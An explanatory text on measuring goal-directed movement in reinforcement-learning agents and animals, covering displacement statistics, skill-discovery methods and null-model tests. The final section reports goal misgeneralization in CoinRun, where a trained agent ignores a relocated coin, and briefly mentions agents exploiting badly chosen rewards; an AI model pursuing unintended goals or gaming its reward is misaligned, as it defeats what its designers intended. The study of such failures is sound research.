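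Growth exponents describe continuing movement, so they can be misleading for an agent that finishes its task. An agent that goes straight to a goal 40 units away, at one unit per step, has a squared displacement of 400 after 20 steps and 1,600 after 40, which gives an exponent of 2. If the evaluator keeps recording the agent's position after it stops, the squared displacement is still 1,600 at step 100. The exponent calculated from steps 20 and 100 is only 0.86, which is lower than a random walker's.

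Leaving out finished episodes causes another error. Suppose an agent walks to the goal in half of its episodes, which end on step 40, and stands still in the other half. At step 39, its mean squared displacement is about 760. At step 41, only the stationary episodes are still running, so the average is zero. Evaluators can avoid this by carrying forward each finished episode's last position, as long as they fit the exponent only to steps before the first arrival.

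Walls also stop the growth. In a circular arena with a radius of 10 units, a random walker that starts at the centre eventually becomes about equally likely to be anywhere, and its mean squared displacement levels off near 50. The circler's squared displacement reaches 50 at the far corner of its square and returns to zero on every lap. Both have a long-run exponent of about zero, the walker because the walls confine it and the circler because it repeats the same path.

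### Pooling episodes with different goals

Navigation tests often place the goal somewhere new in each episode. An evaluator who averages the raw displacement vectors can then mistake good navigation for random scatter.

If an agent reaches every goal, and the goals are spread evenly in all directions at a distance of 40 units, its displacement vectors cancel and its drift is zero. Its mean squared displacement is 1,600, and by the identity all of this is endpoint variance. A persistent walk with $c = 0.9$ has almost exactly the same drift and mean squared displacement after 94 steps. An agent that ignores the goal and always walks 40 units east would look better than either, with a drift of 40 and no variance.

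An evaluator can measure displacement relative to each episode's goal by rotating every displacement vector so that the line from the start to the goal points the same way in all episodes, then averaging the vectors. The component along that line is the projected displacement, and the perpendicular component shows how far the agent strayed to the side.

| Policy | Raw drift | Raw variance | Drift relative to goal | Variance relative to goal |
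|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches every goal | 0 | 1,600 | 40 | 0 |
| Always walks 40 units east | 40 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| Persistent walk, 94 steps | 0 | about 1,600 | 0 | about 1,600 |

Rotating the vectors reverses the order of the first two policies. The evaluator still needs to account for distance if some goals are farther away than others. With half of the goals at 10 units and half at 70, a perfect policy has an average projected displacement of 40 and a variance of 900, because it correctly travels farther in some episodes. Dividing each displacement by the distance to its goal gives 1 in every episode and removes this variance.

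Another option is to average the error vector $x_T - g$, which is zero for a perfect policy wherever the goals are. The evaluator should still rotate each error so that the goal directions line up. If an agent always stops 5 units short and the goals lie in all directions, its raw errors cancel and look like random scatter with a variance of 25. After rotation, they show a consistent shortfall of 5 units with no scatter.

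Varying the starting position creates a similar problem. If an agent starts from random points around a single goal and always reaches it, its final positions have no variance but its displacements do. If it never moves, its displacements are all zero, but its final positions vary as much as its starting positions. An evaluator therefore has to state whether they are using final positions or displacements. In a maze, straight lines can pass through walls, so the average and variance of geodesic progress are more useful than rotated vectors.

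### What low variance can mean

Engineers who want a robot to behave predictably usually prefer a low endpoint variance, but an agent can have one without reaching its goal. In the running example, the arriver, the circler and the straight runner all have an endpoint variance of zero, but only the arriver reaches the goal. The random walker's variance is 100.

The three agents with no variance illustrate three explanations for it. The arriver could be correcting small errors so it always finishes at the goal. The straight runner could be repeating a fixed habit in an environment that never disturbs it. The circler ends where it started, so on this measure it looks the same as an agent that stands still. Drift separates the circler from the other two, and drift relative to the goal separates the arriver from the straight runner. Neither measure shows whether the arriver is correcting errors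 or just repeating its steps.

Low variance may also come from the test setup. If the policy always takes its most probable action, and the simulator has no randomness and starts every episode in the same state, all episodes will be identical and the variance will be zero, whether the policy is good or bad. To learn about control, the evaluator has to introduce disturbances, for instance by shifting the starting position or pushing the robot. The final positions of an agent that corrects its course will then vary less than those of an agent that repeats the same actions.

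High variance can also be harmless. If an agent has to reach either of two charging stations and uses each half the time, its final positions will scatter widely although every episode succeeds.

### Spread within and between skills

Researchers have used these measures most directly in skill discovery, which trains an agent to produce varied behaviours without a task reward. At the start of each episode, the software draws a random code $z$, which the policy receives along with its observations until the episode ends. The policy's behaviour for a given code is a skill. A second policy, the controller, can later carry out a task by choosing one skill after another.

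The total endpoint variance over all episodes then splits into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within a skill} + \text{variance of the skills' mean end points}$$

Suppose an agent has four skills that take it exactly 20 units north, east, south and west. The variance within each skill is zero and the variance between skills is 400. Another agent ignores the skill code and picks one of the four directions at random in each episode, so its total variance is also 400 but all of it is within skills. The agents' pooled end points look the same, yet a controller can steer only the first agent. Spread within a skill is undesirable because the controller can't predict where the agent will go, but spread between skills is useful because it gives the controller more places to choose from.

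Variance within a skill matters more when a controller uses many skills in a row. If the errors of the skills are independent, their variances add. Ten skills that each move the agent 5 units east, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, move it 50 units with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If each skill has a standard deviation of 4 units, the total is about 12.6. A controller that checks the agent's position between skills can correct some of this error, but the corrections take extra steps.

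### Variance within a skill: DADS

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, designed a method, DADS, to produce skills with predictable results. The method trains a model $q$ that estimates how likely each next state $s'$ is, given the current state $s$ and the skill. The agent's reward for a step is

$$r = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}$$

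where $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are randomly drawn skills. If the model gives the actual next state a probability of 0.8 under the agent's own skill and 0.1 on average under the others, the reward is $\log 8$, or about 2.1. If every skill would lead to that state equally often, the reward is 0. The agent therefore earns most when its movement is predictable from its skill and different from what other skills would produce.

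Sharma and colleagues compared DADS with DIAYN, an earlier method that rewards an agent for visiting states from which a second network can predict its skill. They calculated the standard deviation of the Ant robot's position at each step, divided it by the robot's distance from the origin and averaged over skills. Dividing by distance keeps a robot from scoring well just because it hardly moves. A standard deviation of 1 unit gives a ratio of 0.05 for a robot that has gone 20 units and 0.5 for one that has gone 2.

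DADS had a much lower ratio than DIAYN, although the researchers had helped DIAYN by letting its second network see only the robot's x- and y-coordinates. Giving DADS the same restriction reduced its variance further. They then trained a controller to steer the Ant to various goals with each method's skills. It succeeded with the DADS skills but failed with the DIAYN skills. This is consistent with high variance making skills hard to combine, but the two sets of skills came from different training methods and may have differed in other ways.

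They scored navigation by averaging the distance to the goal over an episode's steps and dividing by the starting distance. A lower score is better, and arriving early lowers it. Over 100 steps, if the arriver's last position is carried forward, it would score about 0.2 and the straight runner about 1.7. The measure uses the distance to each episode's own goal, so pooling episodes with different goals doesn't cause the error described earlier.

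### Skills that stay in one place: LSD

A skill can be easy to recognise without moving the agent far. In *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trace this to mutual information, which many skill-discovery methods maximise. It measures how much an observer can learn about the skill from the agent's states. If the observer can distinguish eight skills by their end points, the mutual information is 3 bits whether those points are one centimetre or ten metres apart. Holding a slightly different pose for each skill is much easier to learn than walking to a different place.

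Park and colleagues found that the Ant robot learned to hold various static postures when trained with DIAYN or DADS, unless they restricted the methods to its coordinates. They also measured the average difference between the first and last states of an episode. For both the Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, this difference was smaller after training with either method than for a policy of random actions. The states included joint angles as well as position, so this measure is broader than net displacement.

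This seems to conflict with the walking skills that Sharma and colleagues reported for DADS. The difference may be partly because they used the restriction to coordinates for their main numerical tests on the Ant. The two studies also differed in training details. An evaluator who measured only the variance within each skill could give an excellent score to a set of postures.

Park and colleagues' alternative, LSD, rewards the agent for changing its state. A network $\phi$ maps each state to a vector, and the reward for moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ is

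$$\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big) \cdot z$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total for an episode is $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)) \cdot z$. An agent that returns to its starting state earns nothing, as with undiscounted potential-based shaping. The method also requires that $\phi$ never exaggerate distances:

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert \le \lVert x - y \rVert$$

Under this constraint, the agent can receive a large reward only by ending in a state very different from its first. Without it, the network could assign vectors that are far apart to nearly identical states, and the agent could receive a large reward for a tiny movement. If $\phi$ returned the agent's coordinates, a skill of (1, 0) would reward movement east and a skill of (0, 1) would reward movement north.

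The researchers trained each method eight times and measured "state space coverage" by running 200 randomly chosen skills and counting the squares of ground, with sides of 1 unit, that the robot visited. LSD covered more squares than any other method, including those given help with the coordinates, on both the Ant and a simulated humanoid. On the Ant, removing any one of LSD's three main parts (the constraint, the difference between states or the form of the product) drastically reduced coverage.

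A simpler test measures whether an agent can use such skills to reach a particular place. An agent on an open plane could move up to 1 unit along each axis per step. Park and colleagues trained it in episodes of 10 steps, then gave it 100 steps to reach a random goal without further training. The table shows the share of goals reached when the goal could be up to 10, 20, 40 or 80 units from the origin along each axis.

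| Method | 10 units | 20 units | 40 units | 80 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DIAYN | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| DIAYN, restricted to coordinates | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The restricted version of DIAYN matched LSD on goals within the range it had seen in training, so its skills were precise enough at short distances. It failed on farther goals partly because DIAYN associates a skill with a place, and the skills it selected for unfamiliar places were unlike those it had practised. With LSD, the agent chose the skill that pointed from its current state toward the goal, which it could do at any distance.

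### Measuring distance and spread together: ODPP

Chen, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *A Unified Algorithm Framework for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, built the difference between good and bad spread into the training objective. Their method, ODPP, scores how varied a set of trajectories is by describing each one with a vector, calculating the similarity of every pair and taking the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the resulting table of similarities. The score is

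$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + 1}$$

If ten trajectories have identical vectors of length 1, one eigenvalue is 10 and the rest are 0, so the score is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the ten vectors are all at right angles to each other, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 5. The training objective subtracts this score for trajectories of the same skill and adds it for trajectories of different skills. It also adds a similar score for the variety of states within a single trajectory, which encourages each skill to cross several regions.

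To test the parts of the objective, Chen and colleagues trained agents in two simulated mazes, a room and a corridor. For each version of the method, they collected ten trajectories from different skills. They calculated the mean distance of the final positions from the origin and the standard deviation of each coordinate. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

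| Maze and objective | Mean final distance | Standard deviation in $x$ | Standard deviation in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, information term only | 9.60 ± 0.72 | 5.34 ± 0.52 | 9.24 ± 0.69 |
| Corridor, plus variety of states | 11.04 ± 0.63 | 7.07 ± 0.57 | 9.31 ± 0.73 |
| Corridor, full objective | 14.24 ± 0.65 | 7.49 ± 0.55 | 10.08 ± 0.80 |
| Room, information term only | 11.74 ± 0.58 | 7.42 ± 0.45 | 9.64 ± 0.77 |
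| Room, plus variety of states | 13.01 ± 0.79 | 8.65 ± 0.89 | 9.77 ± 0.63 |
| Room, full objective | 15.35 ± 0.63 | 10.55 ± 0.56 | 11.36 ± 0.52 |

Here a larger standard deviation is better, because each of the ten trajectories comes from a different skill. In the room, the full objective clearly increased both distance and spread. In the corridor, its final two terms increased the mean distance by about 3 units, but the standard deviations rose only slightly, with overlapping intervals.

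The identity for mean squared displacement helps to explain the corridor result. For the full objective, the two standard deviations give a total variance of about 158, while a mean distance of 14.24 requires a mean squared distance of at least 203. The remaining 45 or more must be squared drift, so the end points were centred at least 6 or 7 units from the origin. If the agent started at the origin, its skills therefore tended to lead in the same general direction, perhaps because of the maze's shape. This is a rough calculation from averaged figures, but neither the distance nor the standard deviations alone would have shown the drift.

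The table also doesn't measure scatter within a skill, because it uses only one trajectory from each. An agent that ended somewhere random every time could have produced the same figures. But Chen and colleagues' training objective penalises such behaviour, and they found that the skills helped agents learn to reach goals in the mazes, which would be difficult if the skills were unpredictable.

### Area covered

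Coverage measures how much ground a set of trajectories visits in total, including places the agent only passes through. Repeat visits don't count, so the circling agent's second lap doesn't increase its coverage. Like the pooled endpoint variance, coverage can't distinguish controllable variety from chance. An agent that runs in a random direction regardless of its skill will cover about as much ground as one whose skill determines the direction.

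Coverage also misses skills that don't involve travelling. Park and colleagues trained a version of LSD with 16 separate skills on the Ant. Five of the skills moved the robot across the ground, six rotated it, three held a pose and two flipped it over. The eleven skills that didn't move it across the ground would add little to a count of squares visited, though a controller might need them.

In the preprint *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) increased coverage by using the symmetry of the robot and its surroundings. If the Ant can walk east, it should be able to walk north by making the same movements after a quarter turn. Their method therefore links the skill codes so that rotating a code rotates the behaviour. For a robot that navigated from camera images, they used mirror symmetry instead.

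The evaluation compared the symmetry-aware method with METRA, an earlier method that also rewards distance but measures it by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. Coverage was the share of grid cells visited when each trained agent ran 48 random skills. On the Ant, only cells within 30 units of the origin along each axis counted, the area that mattered for later tasks. The symmetry-aware method covered more of the grid on both robots, with four training runs per method on the Ant and five on the other robot. It also earned higher returns when a controller used the skills to reach goals. Coverage on the Ant varied considerably between runs, and four runs are few for estimating the size of the advantage.

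An evaluator can learn little about such an agent from drift pooled over skills. If four skills are the same movement rotated by successive quarter turns, their displacement vectors add up to zero, whether each skill moves the robot 1 unit or 30.

Coverage figures from different studies are also hard to compare. Chang and colleagues reported a share of a limited area from 48 trajectories, while Park and colleagues reported a number of squares from 200. Adding trajectories or lengthening episodes can increase coverage but never reduce it. The number of squares also depends on their size, since the circler crosses about 20 squares with sides of 1 unit but might stay within a single square with sides of 10. Chen and colleagues use "coverage" for the ground that a single skill crosses and measure it by the mean final distance, so their figures measure a different quantity.

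### When training rewards displacement

Displacement is most informative when the agent was not directly rewarded for it. The Ant robot's standard reward increases with forward movement, so a large forward displacement mainly confirms that training worked. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the reward for an episode was the greatest distance the agent reached from its start, so the return and the maximum displacement were the same measurement.

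LSD's advantage in coverage also comes partly from its reward. The reward favours large changes of state, and the robot can change its coordinates much more than its joint angles. Park and colleagues found that the network $\phi$ had learned to focus on the coordinates. High coverage still shows that LSD did what they designed it to do, which the other methods did not, but it is weaker evidence that the skills are useful for anything else.

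Tests that measure a different kind of success are more convincing. Park and colleagues rewarded HalfCheetah for each evenly spaced hurdle it cleared. They trained a controller on skills from an early and a late stage of skill discovery. The later skills worked better than the early ones with LSD but worse with DIAYN and DADS. The researchers attribute the decline to the robot's growing tendency to hold static poses.

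Rewarding displacement can also lead an agent to move the same way for every skill. Park and colleagues describe this flaw, which would arise if LSD represented separate skills in the usual way, with a 1 in one position of the code and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are four skills, and the agent goes to the same place 40 units away for each. If $\phi$ records that distance in the first position, the agent receives a reward of 40 for the first skill and 0 for the others, or 10 on average, without learning to distinguish its skills.

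They prevented this by replacing the zeros with $-1/3$, so that the codes average to zero. The agent then earns 40 for the first skill and loses 13.3 for each of the other three, for an average of zero. Mean squared displacement alone would not distinguish the flawed agent from one whose four skills lead 40 units in four different directions, since it is 1,600 for both. The variance between skills is zero for the flawed agent and 1,600 for the other.

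## Comparing displacement with movement that has no goal

Suppose an agent ends 20 units from its start after 100 steps. The random walker gets at least that far in about 2 percent of episodes, but a persistent walker whose turning angles have an average cosine of 0.9 does so in about 79 percent. Whether the displacement is unusual therefore depends on the kind of movement, so an evaluator has to compare it with a null model of movement without a goal to interpret it.

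### The test step by step

The evaluator chooses a null model, then simulates many paths from it or calculates the distribution of their displacements. The test result is the share of null paths with a displacement at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a share below 5 percent counts as evidence against the null model, but the share is not the probability that the agent has no goal.

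For the random walk, a short formula can replace the simulation. After $n$ independent steps of length 1, the east and north coordinates each have a mean of zero and a variance of $n/2$, and for large $n$ both are approximately normal. As *When to be discrete* explains, the distance from the start then follows a Rayleigh distribution, which gives

$$P(D \ge d) \approx e^{-d^2/n}$$

With 100 steps, the probability that a random walk ends more than $d$ from its start is 0.05 when $d = \sqrt{100 \ln 20}$, or about 17.3. If an agent ends farther away than that, we can reject the random-walk null hypothesis at the 5% level.

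The test often misses a weak tendency to move in one direction. An agent that drifts 0.05 units east per step passes the threshold in only about 9 percent of 100-step episodes, so failing the test in one episode is not evidence that an agent has no goal.

Persistence causes the opposite error. The persistent walk has a mean squared displacement of 1,720 after 100 steps. If its coordinates were normally distributed, which is only roughly true, it would pass the threshold with probability $e^{-300/1720}$, or about 84 percent. An evaluator using this null would usually conclude that the agent was moving toward a goal, when it only tends to keep its last heading. With the persistent walk as the null, the threshold rises to roughly 72 units.

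An evaluator who knows where the goal is can run the same test on projected displacement. Under the random-walk null, the 5 percent threshold is about 11.6 units toward the goal. The persistent walker still exceeds this threshold in about 35 percent of episodes, but its average projected displacement over many episodes is zero if it starts in random directions. If it always starts facing the goal, it moves about 10 units toward the goal on average before it loses its initial heading. The null model therefore has to start with the same headings as the agent.

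### Nulls built from the agent's own path

Biologists usually estimate persistence from the animal's recorded path. *Measuring site fidelity and spatial segregation within animal societies* argues that synthetic paths should keep the original step lengths and turning angles. It criticises earlier studies of ants and bumblebees that built synthetic paths by picking random positions from the tracks of several nestmates. Such a path can jump across the nest in a single step. An evaluator who shuffled positions from different episodes would make the same mistake.

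There are two common ways to generate the turns. *Evidence for a consistent use of external cues by marine fish larvae* uses both to test whether swimming larvae keep to one direction more consistently than their turns alone would predict. One null model draws turns from a von Mises distribution, a bell-shaped curve for angles. It can generate any number of paths but assumes that real turns follow the curve. The other resamples the turns from each trial, which avoids that assumption but relies on a limited number of observations.

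Unusually small displacements can also be informative. *Quantitative analysis of changes in movement behaviour within and outside habitat* compares each butterfly's path with 1,000 simulated persistent walks. It interprets a displacement well below the simulated ones as a tendency to turn back, for instance at the edge of a habitat, and one well above them as unusually straight movement. A test that looked only for large displacements would miss the circler's loop, even though shuffling its straight steps and left turns would typically produce paths that end about 20 units from the start, with well under 1 percent ending exactly where they began.

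Comparison with a null built this way can detect the biased walk that moves an average of 0.5 units per step in its preferred direction. The cosine of that walk's turning angle averages only 0.25, so 5 percent of persistent walks with the same turns end more than about 22 units from the start. The biased walk typically ends about 51 units away and exceeds the 22-unit threshold almost every time.

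But the same null fails completely for an agent that never turns. The arriver and the straight runner both have turning angles of zero, so every synthetic path is a straight line of the same length and the share is 100 percent. If an agent keeps its course through many small turns, a null built from those turns will include much of the straightness the evaluator wants to explain. The evaluator then needs a null from another source, such as untrained agents.

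### Worms that keep a course without a known destination

Peliti, Chuang and Shaham (2013), in *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli*, used a null model of movement with no goal to study *C. elegans*, a tiny worm common in laboratory research. They took worms off their food, placed each alone on an agar plate 22 centimetres across and tracked it for 30 to 80 minutes. They recorded 42 paths with a camera and 250 with flatbed scanners. Many worms kept a steady course for tens of minutes, although a worm's heading typically had no measurable relation to its heading a minute or so earlier.

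For each path, the researchers found the correlation time, which is the delay after which headings were no longer correlated, and kept only positions separated by that delay. They then drew steps and turns at random from the thinned path to build 100,000 synthetic paths with the same number of steps. The directionality index is the share of synthetic paths whose net displacement was at least as large as the worm's, so a low index means strongly directional movement.

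If the worms had been persistent walkers, about 5 percent of them would have had an index below 0.05. Instead, 29 percent of the scanner paths and 28 percent of the camera paths were below that value.

A worm might turn often at first and rarely later, and drawing its turns at random would scatter them along the path and break up its long straight stretches. Peliti and colleagues therefore tested the camera paths against a stricter null, the mirror model. They divided each path into smooth runs and sharp turns, kept everything in its original order and reversed the direction of each turn with probability one half. The synthetic worm turned as sharply as the real one and at the same moments, but sometimes to the other side. Under this null, 33 percent of the paths still had a probability below 0.05.

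Another difficulty is that the researchers stopped tracking a worm when it reached the edge of the plate, while the synthetic worms had no edge. A worm that happened to reach the edge early therefore had a large displacement for the length of its recording. For a random walker on a circular plate, this could raise the expected 5 percent to about 9 percent, which is still far below 29 percent.

The researchers also measured how each path's length shrank as they spaced the recorded positions farther apart. The measured length of a straight path stays the same (an exponent of 0), while a random walk's length falls in proportion to the interval raised to the power −0.5. At intervals of about eight minutes, half of the worms had exponents above −0.3, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the mirror paths.

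Peliti and colleagues then looked for something that the worms might be heading toward. The worms shared no preferred direction. When two worms crossed the same plate one after the other, their directions were unrelated. Worms that started off-centre showed no preference for the nearest edge, except on one batch of plates about three weeks old, where they tended toward the edges. Mutant worms that lacked a single sense, such as the ability to detect temperature or oxygen, still kept a course, but mutations in two genes that several senses depend on abolished the behaviour.

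The researchers concluded that external cues may not drive the worms' long-range movement, and suggested that a worm might keep its course by sensing its own body. The worms moved farther than two null models predicted, although they had no known destination. *Toward the Quantification of a Conceptual Framework for Movement Ecology* notes that researchers have frequently found animal movement that deviates from the persistent-walk null. Moving farther than this null predicts shows that the movement involves more than short-term persistence, but does not show that it involves a goal.

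### A test for drift in migrating cells

When several paths share a possible direction, an evaluator can test their drift in that direction instead of the length of each displacement. Young, Bergner and colleagues (2014), in *Colonizing while migrating*, did this for neural crest cells, which migrate along the gut of a mouse embryo and form the gut's nervous system. Most of these cells travel in chains, but some lose contact with the others for a few hours. The study tested whether these solitary cells still head along the gut.

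Young and colleagues tracked 21 solitary cells and fitted a constant velocity to each cell's displacement along two axes. The average drift was 0.020 ± 0.062 micrometres per minute along one axis and 0.020 ± 0.078 along the other. Given how much the cells varied, they judged both values close enough to zero to conclude that the cells had no preferred direction.

The ± figures are standard deviations, which measure how much individual cells differ. Dividing them by $\sqrt{21}$ gives the standard errors of the averages, about 0.014 and 0.017. Both estimates are within 1.5 standard errors of zero, so the drift was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

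The 95 percent confidence intervals for the drift of solitary cells exclude values above roughly 3 micrometres per hour along either axis. In a separate comparison, cells touching others advanced along the gut at an average of 12.4 micrometres per hour. The data therefore support the claim that solitary cells lack the drift of cells in chains, but don't rule out a smaller drift.

Young and colleagues also fitted a growth exponent to each cell's squared displacement. The average was 1.35 ± 0.58, which they described as approximately 1, the value for a random walk. By the same calculation, the standard error of this average is about 0.13, so the average is 2.8 standard errors above 1. An average exponent of 1.35 over tracks that mostly lasted two or three hours looks more like a persistent walk without drift than a simple random walk.

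### Random actions and untrained networks

Unlike biologists, evaluators of artificial agents can run an agent that has learned nothing. As a baseline, they usually use one that picks each action uniformly at random. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) warns that the meaning of this baseline depends on the environment. Random actions hardly affect the agent's surroundings in Minecraft but could do great damage in other environments.

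The word "random" can also describe very different kinds of behaviour. A robot that chooses at random between turning left, turning right and moving forward will mostly stay near its starting point. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used a more capable random baseline. The agent repeatedly picked a direction, turned that way up to 5 times, then moved forward up to 20 times. The researchers chose the two limits that let the agent eat the most apples. In the terms used here, their baseline is closer to a persistent walk than to a random one.

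Random actions also don't show how an agent's network behaves before training. Adamczyk (2025) studied this in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, using a simple model where each action moves the agent directly. With fixed random weights, the agent moved ballistically, in a nearly straight line. With a newly initialised network at every step, it moved diffusively, in a new random direction each time.

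The fixed network produces straight paths because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. After one step, the agent is still close to where it was, so the network chooses almost the same action again. Adamczyk proved a limit on how far such a path can bend. Suppose the agent moves at most $\delta$ per step, and the action changes by at most $L_\pi$ for each unit of distance between two positions. If the first action is $c$, then in this model

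$$\lVert (x_t - x_0) - ct \rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,L_\pi\,t^2$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.001$, the agent is at most 0.8 units from a straight course after 40 steps and 5 units after 100. This limit grows with the square of time, so it guarantees straight movement only for short periods. A real robot's joints and ground contact may also complicate the relation between actions and movement.

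An untrained network can have a large net displacement and a straightness near 1. An evaluator who compares a trained agent only with random actions might therefore credit training with straightness that the network had from the beginning. A fairer comparison also includes many untrained networks of the same design, each with fixed weights for a whole episode. The evaluator then finds the share of these networks that travel at least as far as the trained agent.

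These untrained networks must also draw their initial weights from the same distribution as the trained network did. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) found that networks playing a simplified form of poker behaved much more alike when initialised with a standard software package's default method than with the paper's own method. A baseline with the wrong initialisation could therefore make the range of untrained behaviour look too narrow.

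Some agent designs can do more than move in a straight line, even without training. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019) used a search to find network structures that could perform tasks without having their weights trained. An untrained baseline shows how much of an agent's performance comes from its design.

Neither untrained networks nor random actions always cover more ground. *Random Actions vs Random Policies* (Hanna, Coninx and Doncieux, 2022) compared them as ways to collect data about a robot's movements. The networks chose extreme actions more often, and in a task with a ball hanging from a cup, they moved the ball through a wider range of positions. With a robot arm among walls, extreme actions led to collisions that ended the episode early, and random actions covered more ground. Without the walls, the two methods performed similarly.

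The number of untrained networks tested limits what an evaluator can conclude. If none of 20 networks travels as far as the trained agent, the true share of untrained networks that would do so could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If none of 100 does, this limit falls to about 3 percent.

### Faults that distort the comparison

**Episodes that end on success.** The arriver stops after 40 steps at a displacement of 40. About 39 percent of persistent walks of 100 steps get at least as far, so the arriver looks unremarkable compared with them. A persistent walk of 40 steps could match it only by going perfectly straight. But matching the number of steps isn't enough, because a persistent walker that reaches the goal by chance also stops there, so every successful episode has a displacement of about 40. The null walkers should face the same goal and stop when they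 reach it, and the evaluator should count failed episodes as well as successful ones.

The random-walk threshold rises from 17.3 units for 100 steps to 24.5 for 200, so a single threshold would favour agents that survive longer. Peliti and colleagues avoided this by giving each synthetic path the same number of steps as the path it imitated. The resulting index means the same thing for short and long paths, so they can be pooled.

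**Walls and other agents.** Once a random walker is equally likely to be anywhere in a circular arena with a radius of 10 units, the correct 5 percent threshold is about 9.7 units from the centre, and the walker can never reach the open-plane threshold of 17.3. In *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, termites walked much less straight among 1,000 nestmates than alone, and a simulation suggested that physical blocking could explain most of the change. A null model for a robot in a crowd therefore needs to include the crowd.

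Thinning the sampled positions of a persistent walk weakens its persistence. As Bailey and Claridge discuss, it can also create correlations between successive turns that the original walk did not have. A null model fitted to thinned positions will lack those correlations if its turns are drawn independently. Where possible, it is safer to simulate every step and then thin the simulated paths in the same way as the recorded ones.

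Bailey and Claridge also use thinning to distinguish persistence from bias. In a persistent walk with an average cosine of 0.9, keeping every second position lowers the average to about 0.85. In a biased walk with the same starting average, it rises to about 0.95, because the random parts of neighbouring steps partly cancel while the bias remains. This difference clearly separated the two kinds of walk in simulated paths of 100 steps. The method also agreed with an earlier, more laborious analysis of four beetles, one of which neither method could classify. They present it as a rule of thumb rather than a formal test.

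An evaluation can include too few training runs. An evaluator who records 1,000 episodes from one trained agent learns a lot about that agent, but has only one example of what the training method produces. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* tested its method with hundreds of seeds, which are numbers that determine the random choices in a training run, and found that performance on standard locomotion tasks varied greatly from seed to seed.

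Hanna and colleagues point out that the samples from an untrained network's episode are not independent, because they all come from one trajectory. With an average cosine of 0.9, 1,000 steps give about as much information about an agent's drift as 53 independent steps. A test that treats all 1,000 as independent will greatly overstate the certainty of its result. The evaluator can avoid this by calculating one value per episode and comparing those values.

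### A procedure for reporting

The following procedure is a synthesis of the sources in this section, none of which sets it out in this form.

1. State the measure, the number of steps, the recording interval and the rules for ending an episode.
2. Choose the nulls before looking at the results. Include random actions, with an exact description of how the agent draws them, a persistent walk and untrained networks with the same design and initialisation.
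3. Run every null in the same surroundings as the agent, with the same starting positions, headings, time limit and stopping rule. If this is impossible, say which conditions differ.
4. For each episode, report the share of null paths that travel at least as far as the agent, and check for unusually small displacements too.
5. Across episodes, compare the number of shares below 0.05 with the 5 percent expected by chance. Report drift with its standard error, so that readers can see how large an undetected drift might be.
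6. Give the number of training runs and the number of episodes from each, and show how much the results vary between runs.
7. Say which nulls the agent beat. To claim that it moves because of the goal, also test what it does when the goal is somewhere else.

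## Moving the goal, and what goal-directedness means

An agent that beats every null model is not just wandering, but its movement could have several explanations. If the goal is at (40, 0) in every episode, the agent may be heading for the goal, for that spot on the map, or east. More episodes with the goal in the same place wouldn't distinguish these explanations, so the evaluator has to change something and see how the agent responds.

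### What moving the goal can separate

Four different policies can all reach (40, 0) from (0, 0) in 40 steps. The first seeks the goal. The second goes to (40, 0) whether or not the goal is there. The third takes exactly 40 steps east and stops, and the fourth keeps walking east until the episode ends. The table shows where each policy finishes when the evaluator moves the goal to (0, 40), and when the goal stays at (40, 0) but the agent starts at (0, 20).

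| Policy | Final position, goal moved | Progress, goal moved | Final position, start moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the goal | (0, 40) | 40 | (40, 0) |
| Goes to the place (40, 0) | (40, 0) | −16.6 | (40, 0) |
| Takes 40 steps east | (40, 0) | −16.6 | (40, 20) |
| Keeps walking east | (100, 0) | −67.7 | (100, 20) |

Moving the goal distinguishes the policy that seeks it from the others. The next two policies still behave identically and can be told apart only by changing the starting position. When the goal moves, net displacement doesn't distinguish the first three policies, because it is 40 for all of them.

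The goal also has to move far enough. If it shifts only from (40, 0) to (40, 5), an agent that goes to the old location still makes 35.3 units of progress, about 88 percent of the distance to the new goal. An evaluator who tested only small shifts might conclude that the agent follows the goal imprecisely.

### Agents that went to where the reward used to be

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few routes. The researchers then placed the coin at random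 locations the character could reach.

The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Unlike the agents in the reward loops described earlier, which scored well on a badly chosen reward, this agent had a correct reward and scored poorly on it once the coin moved.

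An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. Agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than this calculated rate, so the coin had some influence on them. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

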